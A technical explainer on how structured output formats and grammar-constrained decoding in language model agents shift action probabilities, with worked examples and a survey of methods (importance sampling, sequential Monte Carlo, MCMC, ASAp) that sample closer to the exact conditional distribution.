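# Does forcing structured output formats change what language model agents choose?

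## How language models are made to answer in a fixed format

A language model agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and other software carries out the decision. The agent might sort a mailbox, look up an order or edit files. Software cannot act reliably on loose prose, so developers usually make the model answer in a fixed format. This is often a JSON object, which represents data in plain text as named fields and values. It may also be a tool call, which names a function and its arguments for the surrounding software to run. Structured output is any output that has to follow a fixed format, whether the developer asks for the format in the prompt, enforces it while the model writes, or does both. A format limits what an answer can look like, which can also change which answer the model gives.

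### From a prompt to an action

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a common word, a fragment of a rarer one or a run of punctuation. Given the prompt and the text written so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A token with score s gets probability exp(s) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Separate software, the decoder, then picks one token and appends it to the text. The process repeats until the decoder picks a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

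Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after a temperature setting has sharpened or flattened them. If the model gives one action a probability of 40% and another 30%, greedy decoding never produces the second action, while sampling from the unaltered probabilities produces it about 30% of the time.

An agent's "choice" is a string produced in a loop between the model and an application. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes this loop in five steps. The application sends a prompt with a list of tools, receives a tool call, runs the matching code, sends the result back, and receives a final answer or more calls. The call has no effect until the third step, which depends on software finding the call in the model's output. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a version in which a system prompt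 (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's message) tells the model how to format a call, and text-matching patterns extract it.

For example, an agent that tidies a mailbox may either archive a message or delete it. If the model writes that it would archive the message but somebody should check the attachment first, a person can understand the reply, but a program looking for a field named `action` finds nothing. If the model writes `{"action":"archive"}`, the program archives the message, but the format has no field for the remark about the attachment.

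### Degrees of strictness

The loosest method is to describe the format in the prompt, which doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. The model may add text around the JSON, omit a field or invent an action that wasn't offered, so developers have long checked each output and retried the failures.

JSON mode, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, guarantees that the output parses as JSON, barring cases such as a reply cut short. It does not guarantee any particular fields, so `{"mood":"hesitant"}` and `{"action":"archive"}` both pass. OpenAI's guide *Structured outputs* still requires developers to ask for JSON in the prompt. Without that request, the model may produce blank space until it hits the token limit, because blank space is legal before a JSON object begins and a rule that blocks only illegal tokens can let it continue. The API (the interface through which programs reach the model)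 therefore rejects any request whose context lacks the word "JSON".

Schema enforcement goes further. A schema is a machine-readable description of which outputs are valid: their fields, types and permitted values. For the mailbox agent it could be this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "action": { "type": "string", "enum": ["archive", "delete"] }
  },
  "required": ["action"],
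  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `enum` lists the only allowed values, and the last line forbids any other field. Apart from spacing, exactly two outputs satisfy the schema.

OpenAI guarantees output that matches the schema unless the model refuses on safety grounds or something interrupts the output. A refusal arrives in a separate field. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a similar guarantee with similar exceptions, and adds that a permitted value may come back with different capitalization, so code that compares strings exactly can fail on a valid answer. Neither company guarantees that the values are correct. OpenAI warns that the model will try to fill the schema even when the input has nothing to do with it. For example, the mailbox agent will probably still choose to archive or delete a blank message.

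The guarantee also covers only part of the JSON Schema language, and the part differs by provider. OpenAI accepts schemas that contain themselves and, for most models, numeric limits. Anthropic accepts neither. Most of Anthropic's software helpers move a constraint such as `minimum: 100` from the schema into the field's description, and some check the finished response against the original limit. The same limit can therefore be enforced during decoding at OpenAI but serve as a hint to the model at Anthropic. Google has a comparable feature, the response schema. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) describes all three providers' versions as the same technique and quotes Google's warning that it may reject very large or deeply nested schemas.

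Field order and added instructions are also relevant to what a model chooses. OpenAI's output follows the order of the fields in the schema, while Anthropic puts required fields before optional ones. When a developer turns the feature on, Anthropic also automatically adds a system prompt explaining the expected format, so the model is always told about the format being enforced.

Tool calls bring in another decision, namely whether to leave ordinary text at all. Providers control it with a setting separate from the schema:

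| What the model may do | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in text or call tools | `auto` | `auto` | Auto |
| Must call some tool | `required` | `any` | Any |
| Must call one named tool | forced function | `tool` | Any, with one allowed name |
| May not call a tool | `none` | `none` | None |

The Google column follows Google Cloud's *Enum FunctionCallingConfig.Types.Mode*, which also lists a Validated mode that constrains the model to either a function call or a text reply. The middle two rows are forced tool calls, in which the model must call a tool and may not answer in text. OpenAI can also restrict calls to a subset of the tools, as can the open inference engine mistral.rs. In an example on the mistral.rs documentation page *Allowed tools*, the request describes a weather tool and a flight-booking tool, requires a call, and allows only the weather tool.

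Forcing a call can also remove the text that would have come before it. Under `any` or `tool`, Anthropic writes the start of the model's reply, so the model can't explain the call first, even if the prompt asks it to. Developers also can't combine these settings with thinking, the reasoning a model generates before its reply. Some newer models don't allow forced calls at all. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic accepts only `auto` and `none` and returns an error for a forced call, and its *Migration guide* gives the same rule for Fable 5.1. A developer who needs a call from these models has to ask for it in the prompt.

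A separate setting, `strict`, controls whether the arguments must follow their schema. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* guarantees that any call the model makes will have a valid tool name and valid inputs, but not that the model will make a call. Without strict mode, OpenAI offers only best effort. Its older interface, Chat Completions, leaves strict mode off by default. The newer one, Responses, tries by default to convert the schema to a form it can enforce, and if that fails, it falls back to best effort and marks the tool `strict: false`. Two calls that look identical in the logs can therefore differ in whether the format was enforced or only requested.

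### From a schema to a mask

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives a fairly full account of the machinery. Software first converts the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules for building valid strings. The mailbox schema needs two, leaving out optional spaces:

```
output → { "action" : choice }
choice → "archive" | "delete"
```

The decoder must then track its position in the grammar as the text grows. For a schema this small, a finite state machine is enough. It is a set of numbered positions, each with a list of the characters that may come next. The opening position allows only a brace. After `{"action":"` the machine allows `a` or `d`, and after that `a` it allows only `r`. The machine stores only its current position, so it cannot count the open brackets in a structure of unlimited depth. A schema for folders that contain folders also needs a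 stack, which is why OpenAI compiles to grammars. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, found that open engines differ in their approach. Outlines converted schemas into regular expressions, the text patterns that finite state machines recognize, while Guidance and llama.cpp computed their constraints during generation.

Before each new token, a checker tests, for every token in the vocabulary, whether the text so far with that token added could still be completed into a valid output. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) defines the result as a Boolean mask, which is 1 for a token if at least one valid completion exists and 0 otherwise. The decoder sets the probability of every token marked 0 to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. It then chooses the next token from those that remain, using greedy decoding or sampling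 as usual. This method is called local masking or grammar-constrained decoding.

Here is the mask just after `{"action":"`, with invented probabilities and a vocabulary cut down to five tokens:

| Token | Model's probability | Mask | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| `flag` | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| `ask` | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| `delete` | 0.12 | 1 | 0.60 |
| `arch` | 0.06 | 1 | 0.30 |
| `a` | 0.02 | 1 | 0.10 |

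The model put four fifths of its probability on words that are not in the schema, but the finished output will not show this. The checker also allows `a`, because `archive` begins with it. It tests whether a valid ending is possible, regardless of how likely the model was to write one.

The fragments in the table show the main engineering difficulty, which is that tokens don't line up with the units of the grammar. A parser reads text in those units, called terminals, such as a brace, a colon or a quoted string. A tokenizer cuts text into pieces that suit the model, regardless of terminals. A single token such as `":"` can close the field's name, supply the colon and open the value, while `arch` covers only part of one string. This is known as token misalignment, and Park and colleagues use a toy language to show why it complicates the mask. Their language has two terminals: B is an `a` followed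 by `b`s, and C is an `a` followed by `c`s. The terminals must alternate, starting with B. The token `aba` is legal at the start because it completes a B and begins another terminal. That terminal must be a C, so the checker has to block `b` at the next step, even though `b` can follow an `a` elsewhere. To handle this, they compute in advance which sequences of terminals each token could produce from each position in the lexer (the component that groups characters into terminals), and the decoder looks these up as it generates text.

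Misalignment also means that the same string can be split into tokens in several ways. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) gives the example of three opening square brackets, which a tokenizer may split into one, two or three tokens. In the mailbox case, `delete` might be one token or `del` plus `ete`, and the model assigns a separate probability to each split.

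Engines also compute some masks incorrectly. Geng and colleagues separate declared coverage, where an engine accepts a schema without an error, from true coverage, where its constraints permit every valid output and reject every invalid one. They note that true coverage is hard to measure because a schema can have infinitely many instances. An engine that is too lenient eventually produces an output that fails a check, but one that is too strict never produces some legitimate answer, and no error appears. Park and colleagues found existing implementations that were too strict, masking tokens they should have allowed.

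### Where a format can alter the choice

The mask can change the odds between valid answers, such as archiving and deleting, from what they would be among the valid outputs the model writes without it. For example, the model may have given the token `a` a 2% probability as the start of `await`, but if the decoder picks `a`, the schema forces the answer to be `archive`.

The schema leaves out `flag` and `ask`, which had 80% of the probability between them, and no decoder can restore them, however carefully it weighs the two permitted actions. The settings in the mistral.rs example likewise rule out the flight-booking tool, even though the request describes it.

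An instruction to answer in JSON is part of the input, so it can change the model's output probabilities even before the decoder blocks anything. The request effect is the change caused by asking for a format without enforcing it. The enforcement effect is the further change caused by enforcing the format while keeping the prompt fixed. Turning on Anthropic's structured outputs produces both effects at once because it also adds a system prompt.

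The schema's wording and layout also influence what the model chooses. Names and descriptions can reach the model as text, so it may answer differently when an option is called `remove_permanently` instead of `delete`, even if both run the same code. Layout determines how much the model can write before it chooses. OpenAI suggests a separate field for reasoning steps, and its example puts that field before the answer. The mailbox schema has no such field, so unless the model has reasoned beforehand, the first meaningful token it writes is already its decision.

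Switching from text to tool calls can also affect a model's choices, even when no mask restricts which tokens it can produce. OpenAI inserts tool definitions into the system message in a syntax it has trained the model on. Training on tool calls may teach a model different habits than training on conversation. For example, a model that would ask "are you sure?" in a chat might call a delete tool without asking.

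## Why masking tokens is not the same as conditioning on a valid answer

The mask in the mailbox example let the token `a` through however unlikely the model was to finish a valid output from it. Over a whole answer, this can change the odds between valid answers. Measuring the change requires a standard of comparison, and the usual one is exact conditioning: the model's own distribution over whole outputs, restricted to the valid ones and rescaled once. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, gave the first formal statement of how local masking departs from it. (Kanghee Park also led the later work on computing masks efficiently.)

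### Two distributions over the same outputs

Let P(y) be the probability that the unconstrained model writes the complete output y. P(y) is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

Local masking changes every factor in that product. At step t, the decoder adds up the probability that the model gave to the permitted next tokens. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call this sum the feasible mass, written Z_t below. Rescaling divides the probability of each permitted token by Z_t, so a masked decoder writes a valid output y with probability

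```
Q(y) = P(y) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T)
```

where T is the number of tokens in y.

The softmax function automatically rescales the remaining tokens when the scores of banned tokens are set to minus infinity, though some papers treat this rescaling as an optional refinement. *(G)I-DLE* (Lee, 2025) contrasts it with "naive" masking, but Lee's own equations give the same distribution for both procedures. The small differences Lee found between their results must come from something else, such as chance or a detail of the implementation.

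Exact conditioning divides only once:

```
P(y | valid) = P(y) / P(valid)
```

P(valid) is the total probability of all valid outputs. Rejection sampling draws exactly from the model's distribution conditioned on the output being valid, by letting the model write without constraints, discarding invalid outputs and keeping the first valid one. It can be very slow when P(valid) is low. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test scripts for the database engine SQLite, and only 2 of 500 outputs satisfied the grammar.

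Exact conditioning divides every valid output by the same number, so it keeps their relative odds. Masking divides each output by a product that depends on the path the decoder took to reach it. The ratio between the two distributions is

```
Q(y) / P(y | valid) = P(valid) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T)
```

An output therefore gains most from masking when its path runs through steps where the model gave the permitted tokens little probability.

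Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that, to their knowledge, the OpenAI API and the open engines Outlines and XGrammar all use masking. They add that a mask doesn't guarantee a finished output. A decoder can keep opening JSON brackets, each one legal, until it reaches its token limit. When that can happen, the probabilities of the finished outputs under Q sum to less than 1.

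Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation, doesn't remove the difference either. A small model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them, which normally leaves the large model's distribution unchanged. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proved that standard speculative decoding with a mask samples from the masked distribution, not the exact conditional one. In 33 combinations of model and grammar, the samples stayed within 0.007 of the predicted masked distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1.

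### An agent that sends too often

Suppose an agent has drafted a reply to a customer, and its schema allows only two actions. `send_draft` sends the reply, and `ask_user` checks with the user first. The tokenizer splits each name into two tokens. The model gives `send` a probability of 0.6 and `ask` 0.4. It always follows `ask` with `_user`. It follows `send` with `_draft` only 5% of the time and with `_reminder` otherwise, but the schema doesn't include `send_reminder`.

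| Output | Model alone | Local masking | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send_draft` | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| `ask_user` | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| `send_reminder` (not in the schema) | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |

At the first step, both `send` and `ask` can lead to a valid output, so the mask blocks neither, Z_1 is 1, and the decoder picks `send` 60% of the time. After `send`, only `_draft` is valid. The mask removes `_reminder`, Z_2 is 0.05, and rescaling raises `_draft` from 5% to 100%. The agent therefore sends the draft 60% of the time, though the unconstrained model would do so 3% of the time. Exact conditioning on a valid output would give a probability of 0.03 / 0.43, or about 7%.

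Masking takes the 57% that the model gave to `send_reminder` and moves all of it to `send_draft`, only because the two names begin with the same token. Exact conditioning discards that 57% and keeps the model's original odds of 40 to 3 between the valid actions.

Greedy decoding makes the same mistake every time. It picks `send`, because 0.6 is more than 0.4, and the mask then leaves only `_draft`. The resulting action has probability 0.03, even though another valid action has probability 0.40. Developers who set the temperature to zero to get the model's "best" answer can therefore get a valid answer that is much less probable under the model than another valid one.

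Park and colleagues made the same point with binary strings. Their grammar accepts 17 strings: `00000` and every five-digit string that starts with 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the probabilities for a model that writes each digit as 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every five-digit string then has probability 1/32, so exact conditioning gives each valid string 1/17, or about 6%. A masked decoder starts with 0 half the time and must then write four more zeros, so it produces `00000` with probability 1/2. The other sixteen valid strings share the remaining half.

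Masking can make a real model break an instruction in the prompt that it would otherwise usually follow. Park and colleagues asked Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for a binary string that ends with a 1, and without a constraint it complied about 90% of the time. When they enforced a grammar by masking, it complied 30% of the time, even though the grammar allowed eight strings that end with a 1. The model was about equally likely to start with 0 or with 1, and the only allowed string starting with 0 was `00000`, which breaks the instruction.

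### The factor that masking leaves out

To sample from the exact conditional distribution one token at a time, a decoder needs the completion probability, h. This is the chance that the unconstrained model, continuing from a given prefix, ends in a valid output. Bayes' rule then gives the correct probability of the next token v:

```
P(v | prefix, valid) = P(v | prefix) × P(valid | prefix + v) / P(valid | prefix)
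                     = p(v) × h(prefix + v) / h(prefix)
```

In the agent example, h is 0.05 after `send` and 1 after `ask`. Before the first token, h is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.43, which is P(valid). The correct probability of starting with `send` is 0.6 × 0.05 / 0.43, or about 7%. After `send`, the probability of `_draft` is 0.05 × 1 / 0.05 = 1.

This rule agrees with the formula for whole outputs. When the probabilities it gives for each token in a valid output are multiplied together, every h cancels except the first and the last. The first is P(valid), and the last is 1 because the output is finished and valid. The product is therefore P(y) / P(valid).

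Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, identify the rule as a Doob h-transform, a way to condition a random process on a later event. It multiplies the probability of each move between states by the chance of the event from the new state, divided by its chance from the old one. For a language model, the state is the entire text so far. *The Doob-h transform*, a page on a Rutgers University statistics site, gives the example of a random walk on a grid that has to reach a target without hitting a wall. The chance of success falls as the walk approaches a wall, so the transformed walk tends to turn away some distance before reaching it. Masking would block only the steps that make the target impossible to reach.

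Park and colleagues call h expected future grammaticality, Nie and colleagues call it future validity, and Alpay and Senturk call it survival probability. All three papers compare it with the yes-or-no test that masking uses. If a valid ending exists, masking treats h as 1, whether its true value is 0.99 or one in a million.

Decoders don't use h directly because it is very hard to compute. A parser can determine from the grammar alone whether a valid ending exists, but computing h means adding up the model's probabilities for every valid ending, and each probability depends on all the preceding text. Nie and colleagues proved that the exact calculation is #P-hard for general context-free grammars (at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a problem whose individual solutions are easy to check). This is true even for a language model that ignores context. Practical corrections therefore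 usually estimate h or draw extra samples, unless the format has few enough valid outputs to list them all.

### When the two methods agree

Alpay and Senturk prove that masking gives the correct next-token probabilities at a given prefix if and only if h, the probability that the model goes on to complete a valid output, is the same for every permitted token. In that case, h is a common factor that cancels when the decoder rescales the probabilities. For masking and conditioning to agree over whole outputs, this condition must hold at every prefix the decoder can reach.

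The common value doesn't have to be high. If each permitted token had only a 1% chance of leading to a valid output, masking would still be exact at that step. The error depends on the ratio between the tokens' chances. In an example by Alpay and Senturk, the only valid outputs are `a` and `ba`. The model starts with `a` 60% of the time and with `b` 40% of the time, and the chance of a valid output, h, is 0.1 after `a` and 0.01 after `b`. Masking picks `ba` 40% of the time, while exact conditioning picks it 6.25% of the time, because `a` is ten times as likely to lead to a valid output.

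Masking is therefore exact for a choice that the model makes in a single token, as long as every option has the same nonzero chance of being completed. If the options are A and B and the output stops there, h is 1 for both. Masking would also have been exact in the agent example if `send_draft` and `ask_user` had been single tokens with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.40. It would then have picked `send_draft` 7% of the time instead of 60%, a difference due entirely to how the names split into tokens.

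Many real cases fall in between. In the mailbox mask, the permitted tokens were `delete` at 0.12, `arch` at 0.06 and `a` at 0.02. Suppose that without the mask, the model always finishes the first two correctly but continues from `a` to `archive` only 1% of the time. Masking then archives the message 40% of the time, against 33% under exact conditioning. The error is small because the token that masking badly overweights, `a`, had little probability.

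### How far apart they can be

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. KL(Q‖P) is the average, over outputs y drawn from Q, of log(Q(y) / P(y)). It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the distributions are identical.

Alpay and Senturk show that at any one step, the divergence of the masked distribution from the exact one is at most

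```
log(largest h / smallest h)
```

taken over the permitted tokens. Exact conditioning multiplies each token's masked probability by its h and divides by the average h, so no token can be off by more than a factor of largest over smallest.

In the agent example, the ratio is 1 / 0.05 = 20, and the bound is log 20, or about 3.00 nats. The actual divergence is

```
0.6 × log(0.60 / 0.07) + 0.4 × log(0.40 / 0.93) ≈ 0.95 nats
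```

using the unrounded probabilities. (All of it arises at the first step, since both methods leave no choice at the second.) The bound holds but is generous. Maximizing the divergence directly for a ratio of 20 gives about 1.00 nats, so this example is already close to the worst case for its ratio.

They also derive a limit on total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs. This distance runs from 0 to 1 and is easier to interpret. In the example it is 0.53, the difference between 60% and 7%. The limit is the square root of half the log ratio. Here that is 1.22, which is no help because the distance can't exceed 1. The limit is informative only when the ratio is below about 7.4.

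The best figures for real models come from formats with few enough valid outputs to list them all. Nie and colleagues tested the model Qwen3-8B on JSON formats with between 3 and 24 valid strings and found total variation distances between 0.17 and 0.68. An agent choosing from a short list of actions produces similar outputs, so the invented example is not extreme. They also report a distance of 0.82 for a format labelled "JSON action", but this is weaker evidence about real agents because it lies outside the Qwen3-8B range and appears beside results from a toy model.

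The most extreme figure, 0.996, comes from a language of balanced brackets, again with Qwen3-8B. Without masking, the model had about a one in ten million chance of writing a valid string. Few agents face odds this low, but the bracket tests clearly show that masking favors longer strings. With the toy model, masked strings averaged 5.85 characters, compared with 2.77 under exact conditioning, and were more deeply nested. Each extra bracket gives the unconstrained model another chance to break the format. Exact conditioning lowers the probability of longer strings to reflect that risk, but masking cancels the risk at each step by dividing by Z_t.

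This is a bias, so drawing more samples doesn't remove it. For the SQLite scripts, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that the divergence of masked samples from the exact conditional distribution did not fall as they drew more.

### Change that no decoder can avoid

Any method that guarantees a valid output must depart from P if the model sometimes writes invalid ones. For a valid output, P(y) equals P(valid) × P(y | valid). Putting this into the definition of KL divergence splits the total change in two:

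```
KL(Q ‖ P) = KL(Q ‖ P(· | valid)) − log P(valid)
```

The term −log P(valid) is unavoidable. It depends only on the model, the prompt and the format, so it is the same for every decoder that produces only valid outputs. Exact conditioning reduces the other term to zero. Park and colleagues couldn't compute P(valid) in their experiments, but because it is constant, they could use this identity to compare decoders by their divergence from P.

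In the agent example, the total is 0.6 × log(0.60 / 0.03) + 0.4 × log(0.40 / 0.40), or 1.80 nats. The unavoidable part is −log 0.43, or 0.84, and the avoidable part is the 0.95 computed above (they add to 1.79 instead of 1.80 because of rounding). For the SQLite scripts, if P(valid) is 2 in 500, the unavoidable part alone would be about 5.5 nats.

Reddy and colleagues calculate the same total in a different way. At each step, masking moves the next-token distribution by log(1 / Z_t), and their "projection tax" is the sum of these amounts, averaged over masked outputs. In the example, only the step after `send` contributes, so the tax is 0.6 × log 20, which is again 1.80. The tax therefore doesn't separate the change that any valid answer requires from the change that masking adds.

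Lee also derives the result that the word "projection" refers to. At any single step, the masked distribution is the closest one to the model's, in KL divergence, that uses only permitted tokens. Making the smallest possible change at every step can still end up 0.95 nats further away than necessary, because a step that needs no change can lead to a later one that needs a large change. Here, masking leaves `send` at 60% in the first step but then has to replace `_reminder` with `_draft` in the next.

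Exact conditioning is the closest valid distribution to P over whole outputs, but it isn't necessarily what the model would choose if told that reminders were unavailable. It describes what the model does when it happens to write a valid action without a mask, and in those cases it asks the user 93% of the time. A model that puts 57% on sending a reminder may be inclined to send something, but masking preserves that inclination only because the names of the two sending actions start the same way. If the missing action had been called `ask_manager`, masking would have moved its probability to `ask_user`. Finding out what the model would do with the shorter list requires putting that list in the prompt, which changes P.

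Researchers also differ over which distribution to treat as an agent's policy. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) defines the grammar-constrained policy as Q, the distribution of actions the agent sends to its environment, and sums the probabilities of all token sequences that amount to the same action. This is the right quantity for predicting what the deployed system will do, but under this definition the example agent's policy gives a 60% probability to sending an unreviewed draft. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) limits any such reading by noting that its guarantees concern "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers."

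### What low feasible mass implies

A low Z_t means the model would probably have written something else at that point. Reddy and colleagues give the example of a model that would naturally begin "The answer is" but has to begin with a brace. In their illustration, the feasible mass was close to zero for the early tokens and never reached 0.53. They argue that the distortion from such steps accumulates and leads to well-formed but wrong answers.

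Low feasible mass doesn't by itself change the odds between valid answers. Suppose the model gives the opening brace a probability of 1%. The projection tax at that step is log 100, or 4.6 nats, which is more than twice the total in the agent example. But every valid output starts with that brace, so masking divides all their probabilities by the same 0.01. The factor cancels, and the odds between `archive` and `delete` are the same as under exact conditioning. The same is true of any stretch of punctuation and field names that all valid outputs share.

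Conversely, high feasible mass at the moment of choice does not show that masking preserved the odds between answers. In the agent example, Z_1 was 1, so the mask changed nothing at the step where the decoder chose between sending and asking. The distortion appeared only afterwards, when Z_2 fell to 0.05. Masking shifts the odds between answers when the paths to them differ in feasible mass. Reddy and colleagues recognize this, but they describe masking as steering the decoder toward prefixes that are easy to keep valid. Their own formula implies the opposite, because masking divides by the feasible mass and so boosts the paths on which that mass was low.

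Forced tokens can also affect the answer by becoming part of the text the model conditions on. After the decoder writes `{"answer":"`, the model's next-token probabilities may differ from those it would have computed after a sentence of explanation. Reddy and colleagues asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 in a format with a single answer field. It returned 27, the intermediate value of 2x − 1, with a probability of 0.46. The correct answer is 14. Exact conditioning on a valid output would probably not have fixed this, because every valid output starts with the same text and leaves no room for working. When the researchers let the model write an unconstrained draft before applying the same mask, it gave 14 with a probability close to 1.

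## Methods that sample closer to the exact conditional distribution

Rejection sampling, which keeps the first valid output the model writes without a mask, is exact but can be slow. It takes 1/P(valid) attempts on average, which is about 2.3 for the agent that chose between `send_draft` and `ask_user` and about 250 for the SQLite scripts.

Long outputs can take far more attempts. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, consider a model with a roughly constant chance p of an error at each token. The probability that it writes d tokens without an error is (1 − p)^d. If p is 1%, a valid output of 200 tokens takes about 7 attempts, and one of 1,000 tokens takes about 23,000. Most of the alternatives therefore start from a masked decoder, which produces a valid output nearly every time, and try to correct its probabilities.

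### Weights that undo the mask

A masked decoder writes a valid output y with probability Q(y), which is P(y) divided by the feasible masses along the way. Multiplying by those masses undoes the division:

```
w(y) = Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T = P(y) / Q(y)
```

Importance sampling draws many outputs from the masked decoder, gives each one the weight w(y), and rescales the weights to sum to one. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* that the decoder already computes the factors of w(y) when it applies the mask, so the weights take almost no extra computation.

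The binary string example shows that this works. The decoder produced `00000` half the time and each of the other sixteen valid strings 1/32 of the time. On the way to `00000`, the mask removed half the probability at each of the last four steps, so the weight is (1/2)^4, or 1/16. It removed no probability on the way to the other strings, so their weight is 1.

```
00000:              1/2  × 1/16 = 1/32
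each other string:  1/32 × 1    = 1/32
```

All seventeen strings now count equally, and rescaling gives each a probability of 1/17, as in the exact conditional distribution. The total before rescaling is 17/32, which is P(valid), so the average weight of a batch of masked samples is an estimate of P(valid).

The weights correct a batch of samples, but an agent needs one action. The decoder can draw several masked outputs and pick one with probability proportional to its weight. In the agent example, `send_draft` has weight 0.05 and `ask_user` has weight 1. With one draw, the weights have no effect, and the agent still sends the draft 60% of the time. That falls to 38% with two draws and 9% with ten, compared with 7% under exact conditioning.

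Ten draws are enough here because the two distributions are not very far apart. Loula and colleagues cite a result that the number of samples needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target distribution and the one being sampled. Long outputs can make that divergence large. Importance sampling also generates every output in full before weighting it, even when an early step has already made its weight tiny.

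### Reweighting during generation

Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights while the model is still generating the outputs. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Tan and colleagues, 2023) proposed using it to control language models. It takes about as much computation as beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial outputs at once.

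In the version by Loula and colleagues, the decoder stores N partial outputs, called particles, each with a weight that starts at 1. At every step it extends each particle by one masked token and multiplies the particle's weight by Z_t. It then checks whether a few particles hold most of the weight by computing the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which equals N when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. If this falls below a threshold such as N/3, the decoder draws N new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights, which copies heavy particles and usually drops light ones.

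Suppose eight of ten particles in the agent example have reached `send_draft`, with a combined weight of 0.4, and two have reached `ask_user`, with a combined weight of 2. The effective sample size is about 2.9, which is below the threshold of 10/3, so the decoder redraws the particles. On average, fewer than two of the ten new particles hold `send_draft`.

The method becomes exact only as the number of particles goes to infinity, and with one particle it is ordinary masking. Loula and colleagues used ten particles in most of their tests. They isolated the effect of the weights by comparing masked samples with and without them. On text-to-SQL, where Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct turned a question into a database query, the weights raised accuracy from 0.559 to 0.597. The weights also raised the score for writing drug-like molecules from 0.189 to 0.228, but made no real difference for writing formal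 goals for a planning problem (0.086 and 0.083). Larger gains came from adding information the grammar doesn't contain, for example by running partial code on a test case and dropping the particles that crashed.

Weights also let a decoder avoid checking every token in the vocabulary, which takes too long when each check is slow. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin and LeBrun, 2025) describes a decoder that draws a token from the model and checks only that one. If the token fails, the decoder rules it out and draws again. In the mailbox example this takes at most three checks, because only `flag` and `ask` can fail. The accepted token has the same distribution as under masking, but the decoder has not added up the permitted probability, Z_t, so it has to estimate it to compute the weight. The method needed orders of magnitude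 fewer checks than a full mask. The number of checks grows with the KL divergence between the constrained and unconstrained distributions, so the method is fastest when the model would mostly have kept to the format without the constraint.

### Revising a finished output

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which keeps one complete output and repeatedly offers to replace it. Their decoder starts with a masked sample. At each step it keeps some prefix of the current output, lets the masked decoder rewrite the rest, and accepts the new version with probability

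```
min(1, P(new) × q(old | new) / (P(old) × q(new | old)))
```

where q is the chance of proposing one output when starting from the other. This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule. It needs only the ratio of the two outputs' probabilities, so the unknown P(valid) cancels.

They tried three ways of choosing the prefix. One cuts the output at a random position, another cuts more often where the model was uncertain, and the simplest discards the whole output and starts again. With the simplest method, the acceptance ratio reduces to w(new) / w(old). If the current sample is `send_draft`, the sampler would always accept `ask_user`, because 1 / 0.05 is greater than 1. If the current sample is `ask_user`, it would accept `send_draft` only 5% of the time. The chance of sending the draft falls from 60% under masking to about 10% after five steps and 7.2% after ten.

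Every intermediate output of the MCMC method is valid, and Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues proved that the distribution moves steadily toward the exact one as long as the method sometimes restarts from nothing. A developer can therefore stop whenever time runs out. However, the steps have to run one after another, while particles can run in parallel. The researchers used the samples as starting inputs for fuzzers, which look for bugs by feeding software many varied inputs. Fuzzers reached more of the tested code when they started from MCMC samples than when they started from masked samples.

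### Estimating the completion probability

During decoding, the remaining methods multiply the probability of each permitted token by an estimate of h, the completion probability, which masking treats as 1.

Park and colleagues' paper on grammar-aligned decoding introduced ASAp, short for adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures. ASAp estimates how much of the probability after each prefix is valid, starting every estimate at 1 and lowering it as the decoder produces outputs. The decoder stores each prefix it has written and the probability that the mask removed there, then uses these records after each output to update the estimates for earlier prefixes. For example, after the agent writes `send_draft`, the decoder lowers its estimate for `send` to 0.05 because only 5% of the probability after `send` was valid. From then on, it starts with `send` 7% of the time, which matches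 the exact conditional distribution.

The decoder has to write `send_draft` once before it can make the correction. This suits jobs that draw thousands of outputs from one prompt, but an agent usually makes one decision per prompt. Because h depends on the prompt, the stored estimates don't carry over to the next decision, and the first output for any new prompt is a masked sample.

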